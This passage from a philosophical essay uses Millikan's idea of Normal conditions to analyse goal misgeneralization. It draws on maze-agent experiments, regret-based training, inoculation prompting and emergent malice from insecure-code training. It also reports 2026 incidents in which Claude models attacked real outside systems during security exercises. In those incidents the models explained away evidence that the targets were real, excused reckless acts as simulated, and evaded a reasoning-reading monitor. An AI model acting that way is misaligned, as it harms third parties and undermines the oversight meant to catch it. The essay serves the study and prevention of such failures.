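The last row includes an "if" because a network might find walls by their contrast with a grey floor, and a blue floor of the wrong brightness would remove that contrast. A picture of the level doesn't show whether the network depends on it, so one would have to recolour the floor in some training levels and see whether the mouse still finds its way.

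The mouse might also fail on the blue floor even though grey had played no part in its successes. Blue could activate a unit that was inactive throughout training and that pushes the mouse into walls. The absence of blue might then count as a Normal condition, since Millikan's list for the bee dance includes the absence of traps and predators on the route. But if the absence of anything that would interfere counts, we could call the blue floor abnormal only after watching the mouse fail on it, and the verdict would explain very little. A stricter rule would count only the absence of the kinds of interference that sometimes spoiled the efforts of the item's ancestors, as predators did. The mouse would then have failed with all its Normal conditions in place, and the failure would count against the mouse. The stricter rule seems better because it leaves open the possibility that an unfamiliar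 input exposes a fault.

### Distinguishing levels and regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels in a third way, by comparing two goals, the true one (get the cheese) and a proxy (reach the corner). A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible result on the true goal by more than C. This classification doesn't depend on how common a level is or how any particular agent works, so misplaced cheese makes a level distinguishing for both mice, even though it is abnormal for only one of them.

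Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in use. Results range from 0 to 1. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average result over the training levels and in practice comes within a small ε of it. If α ≤ ε, training could return a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls short on the true goal by more than βC.

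The proof simply follows the proxy everywhere. In non-distinguishing levels this costs nothing. In the others it costs at most 1 per level, so the average loss in training is at most

α × 1 ≤ ε

which is too small for training to rule out. With 1% of levels distinguishing, a process that stops within 0.01 of the best average could return the corner mouse. The theorem says only that this can happen. It leaves out which policies a network finds easier to learn, so it doesn't say how likely the corner mouse is.

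The second theorem concerns a different aim. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is what it lost compared with the best policy for that level:

G(π; θ) = best possible result in θ − result of π in θ

Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all mixes of levels. A policy that sees the whole maze can in principle be optimal in every maze, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix in use, so it can't be seriously wrong about the goal. If missing the cheese gives a regret of 1, the corner mouse has an average regret of about 0.01 in training but a worst-case regret of 1, so it would be ruled out for any small ε.

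The guarantee's bound is weaker if the agent can't see everything relevant about the level. The guarantee also requires that the trainers can produce distinguishing levels and give the right reward in them, which is hard if they never thought of the situation.

Regret also excludes cases in which nobody could have done better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training on the levels with the lowest results instead of the highest regret. The program that chose the levels mostly stored mazes in which the cheese was walled off (about 80% of its store for most training mixes), and the mice learned almost nothing. A mouse in such a maze gets a result of 0 but also a regret of 0, since even the best possible mouse couldn't have reached the cheese. This is close to the distinction between a failure due to the world and one that a better-made agent would have avoided.

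### How many distinguishing levels it takes

The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10% and tested the mice on mostly distinguishing levels. With ordinary training, mice in the corner maze and in a maze with keys and chests kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In a third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. The share at which a rare case becomes familiar enough therefore differs between environments.

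The regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on those. When 1% of levels in the corner maze were distinguishing levels, all of these methods produced mice that went for the cheese. The most advanced method also made altered copies of stored levels, and when the researchers gave it exact regrets, it worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tried. With keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible result from the best result so far, because mice rarely achieved a high score there by chance. If there are no distinguishing levels, replaying levels can't help, but altering them can if the alterations can move the cheese.

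So at 1% the corner maze produces both mice in the example, one from ordinary training and one from regret-based training. The comparison isn't clean, however, because regret-based methods replay distinguishing levels more often. The mouse from ordinary training therefore saw those levels less often, and a statistician could say that this explains the whole difference.

Two further experiments avoid that objection. In the maze with the dish, the mouse receives the level as a stack of yes/no grids. One grid marks the cheese, and the researchers marked the dish on anything from one grid to several identical ones. Identical copies add no information, and they leave every probability unchanged:

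p(walls, mouse, cheese, dish, dish, dish) = p(walls, mouse, cheese, dish)

With one grid for the dish, ordinary training produced mice that were fairly resistant to misgeneralization even when distinguishing levels were rare. With more copies of that grid, the mice became much more likely to go for the dish. In the other experiment, ordinary training with 0.1% distinguishing levels produced mice that misgeneralized after 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued on the same mix of levels. In both experiments, mice behaved differently on levels with the cheese off the dish even though those levels were equally rare in training.

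The researchers also tested individual mice by placing the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze layout. Some mice could find it in most positions but had blind spots. When the cheese wasn't in the corner during training, its position was random, so the blind spots don't seem to be positions that were especially rare. Such a mouse presumably relies on some patchier condition, which nobody has identified, rather than on "the cheese is in the corner" or "the cheese is somewhere in the maze."

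### The order of training

A distribution of inputs leaves out the order in which an agent encountered them, which is part of the agent's history. If two agents see the same levels in opposite orders, every input has the same frequency in both histories. Brown and Young studied maze agents that learned to reach one coloured shape and then often another, and asked how far such differences in order affect what an agent later prefers.

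They built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its sequence of training stages. The model gives each feature, such as red or cross-shaped, a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object reaches a fixed target. A simplified version, in which all features are equally easy to learn, all values start at 0 and the target is 4, shows how order can matter:

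1. Train on a red cross. Red and cross each rise to 2.
2. Train on a red diamond. It is already worth 2 because it is red, so red and diamond rise by only 1 each.
3. The final values are red 3, cross 2 and diamond 1.

A red cross is now worth 5 and a red diamond 4. When the two are side by side, the model predicts that the agent will reach the cross first about 73% of the time. Reversing the stages lowers the figure to about 27%, even though the agent has trained on the same mazes. If the objects share no feature, as with a red cross and a blue diamond, the order of the stages makes no difference in this version.

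The trained agents showed the same pattern. A feature that appeared in both stages gained value, while the feature introduced in the second stage gained much less than it otherwise would have. Swapping the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young then tested how much less accurate predictions are when they ignore the order of the training stages. They fitted their model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, and compared it with simpler versions. A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse than the full model, but one that pooled the stages and ignored their order did almost as well. So the order matters beyond the pooled data, but it accounts for only a small part of the variation in these experiments. Each agent had a single random seed and at most two stages of training, and Brown and Young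 suspect that their model doesn't fully capture the effects of order.

The statistical standard loses little by pooling frequencies, but it does lose a difference between agents that Millikan's standard would keep. An agent that enters the second stage already valuing red will reach the red diamond largely because it is red. If the agents work as the model suggests, the explanation of that agent's success has to mention the colour, and a blue diamond would lack a Normal condition. The shape would play a larger part in explaining the success of an agent that began with diamonds.

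### Training a behaviour under an instruction

Another way to change a history is to keep the behaviour that training rewards and change the circumstances in which it is rewarded. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Afterwards it used Spanish and capitals for other questions too. They then repeated the training with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When tested without that sentence, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

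The paper calls the added sentence an inoculation. It also worked when half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model learned to answer in French when the sentence was placed in front of only the Spanish answers.

In Millikan's terms, the instruction looks like a Normal condition for answering in Spanish, because Spanish was the right answer in training when the instruction asked for it. The instruction was present in every training example and absent from every test question, so the test questions seem to lack a Normal condition and are also atypical. The basic experiment therefore can't separate the two standards.

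Models trained to write code with hidden security flaws often become malicious in other ways, such as expressing hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues found that including an instruction that described the flawed code during training prevented most of this, but a very similar instruction that mentioned writing code and not the flaws did not. Removing either instruction for testing makes the test inputs equally unlike the training inputs, so the rarity of the inputs can't explain the difference.

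Another result shows that a condition present in every success need not be a Normal condition. In training, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" accompanied every piece of flawed code. Without it, the model mostly stopped being malicious in general but kept writing flawed code, so it evidently didn't need the instruction to do so.

Tan and colleagues' own explanation, however, is statistical. They think the instruction makes the answers less surprising to the model and so reduces the pressure to change. In a simplified choice between Spanish and English, where p is the probability the model gives to Spanish, training pushes towards Spanish with a strength of

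1 − p

If p is 0.01 without the instruction, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises p to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, and training hardly changes the weights. Here p measures how typical an output is given its input, and a defender of the statistical standard can fairly use it. The placebo fails because it doesn't make the flawed code any more probable.

A concurrent paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), gives a rough mathematical model of the same effect. In it, a number k measures how far a change made in training with the instruction carries over to tests without it. If k is 1, the change is the same with or without the instruction. The model predicts that an instruction that elicits the bad behaviour more strongly will protect better against it.

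The two standards may therefore describe the same process, one by what the answer depended on and the other by how much the weights had to move. Under either standard, it is hard to say exactly which condition the behaviour now depends on. Tan and colleagues found that an ordinary instruction about writing code could bring the general malice back, even though the instruction had not appeared in training and asked for nothing malicious. They tested only supervised training, so it is unclear how far their results apply to agents that learn from reward.

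### The 2026 incidents

All of these cases come from experiments designed to be simple. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reported unplanned failures. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published that July, described three cases in which a model broke into the real systems of outside organizations during a security exercise. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and revised its explanation.

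Anthropic's July explanation resembles the defence of the CoinRun agent. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that the systems were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed.

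Part of the evidence came from a kind of restoration test, in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original records, changed what they saw, and counted how often they continued. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It acted against the target in about 69% of restarts, and in about 67% when researchers added proof that the company was real. Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced the figure to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to 0. Claude Mythos 5 had kept saying that everything was simulated. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed its actions, and only unmistakable evidence stopped it.

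Opus 4.7 may have been acting without a Normal condition. It reasoned that the company must be a permitted target because the exercise network could reach it. If its training exercises were sealed off from the outside, anything it could reach was permitted, and acting on that assumption never did harm. An open connection would then correspond to the moved coin, but this is a guess about its training. Success after a warning shows that the model responds to warnings. It counts as restoring a Normal condition only if clear limits, or a sealed network, helped to explain the model's past successes.

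Anthropic reports that many of Mythos 5's training environments were simulations, so "this isn't real" was usually true there. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks where flaws in the environment made the intended solution unavailable. By the statistical standard, this behaviour was very rare in training. It could still have a function, since a component's whole contribution can come from a few inputs. But the behaviour became less frequent as training went on, which one would not expect if the reward had been strengthening it. It may have been a by-product of something else that training did favour, such as persistence. If so, it has no function of its own and therefore no Normal conditions.

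Reaching a verdict would require knowing how much reward those episodes earned compared with other attempts at the same tasks, whether the tendency existed before reinforcement learning, and whether the parts of the network behind it lasted because they led to reward. Anthropic's account doesn't include this information, and the company says it found no single root cause. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

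The reading that the model was badly made has the most direct support. Anthropic had prepared some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded only stopping. These are distinguishing levels, since a model that pursues the task at any cost does badly in them. Anthropic left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Later it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the midway copy had averaged about 5.2. After the extra training, it averaged 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

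Millikan's standard helps explain why the newer models are hard to test. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and two later models did so in 31% and 33%. The later models did so only after saying, correctly, that the setting was simulated. If the missing condition is that this belief is true, a simulation restores it, so even a perfect score wouldn't show what the models would do when the belief is false.

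### What each verdict advises

If unusual inputs cause the failure, the obvious fix is to flag rare inputs and have the agent stop or ask for help. This is useful when nobody knows what an agent relies on, and it doesn't require explaining the agent's past success. In the maze, it would flag misplaced cheese for both mice, though this is a false alarm for one of them. It would also flag the harmless blue floor, but it would miss the walled-off cheese. A monitor can also make the same mistake as the agent. When Anthropic tested a monitor that read both the models' reasoning and their actions, the monitor flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because talk of a simulation in the reasoning misled it. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

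If sound components failed because a Normal condition was missing, the advice is to restore it. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it has tightened the requirements for outside partners. Restoring the condition is often the quickest remedy, but it depends on controlling the circumstances. It also doesn't work when users don't want the condition. For example, keeping the cheese in the corner doesn't help someone who needs a mouse to find cheese anywhere.

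If the agent was badly made, the answer is to retrain it on distinguishing cases. The mazes and the extra tasks for Mythos 5 suggest that this at least partly works. Trainers must think of these cases, or have a method that finds them, and then reward the right behaviour. They may also have to accept some loss of usefulness, or at least the fear of one.

These measures don't compete. Anthropic has adopted versions of all three, on the view that any one layer of protection will sometimes fail.

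We can't tell from any of these verdicts how often an agent will fail, and Millikan acknowledges this limit in her own theory. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, she holds that a psychology based on biological functions needn't predict what individuals do, because people differ in their constitutions and we have no reason to suppose that most of the norms it describes are usually fulfilled. She thinks we predict one another mainly from past regularities, and do it badly when we have none to rely on. For example, two friends who lose each other at a crowded fair will each try in vain to guess where the other has gone.

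Millikan's norms explain a failure by reference to how a thing is supposed to work. If we say an outboard motor won't start because its spark plugs are wet, we explain what went wrong without saying how often spark plugs get wet. Networks avoid part of the difficulty because copies with the same weights have the same constitution, but whether they work as they're supposed to still depends on their surroundings.

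A forecast therefore needs frequencies from the setting in which people will use the agent:

P(failure) = P(condition missing) × P(failure | missing) + P(condition present) × P(failure | present)

The account of Normal conditions determines which condition belongs in the formula. The corner mouse fails in 90% of levels with misplaced cheese and in none of the others. In training, 1% of levels had misplaced cheese, so it failed 0.9% of the time. If its users misplace the cheese in 80% of levels, it will fail 72% of the time. The cheese mouse trained on the same levels as the corner mouse, but it won't fail in any of the users' levels.
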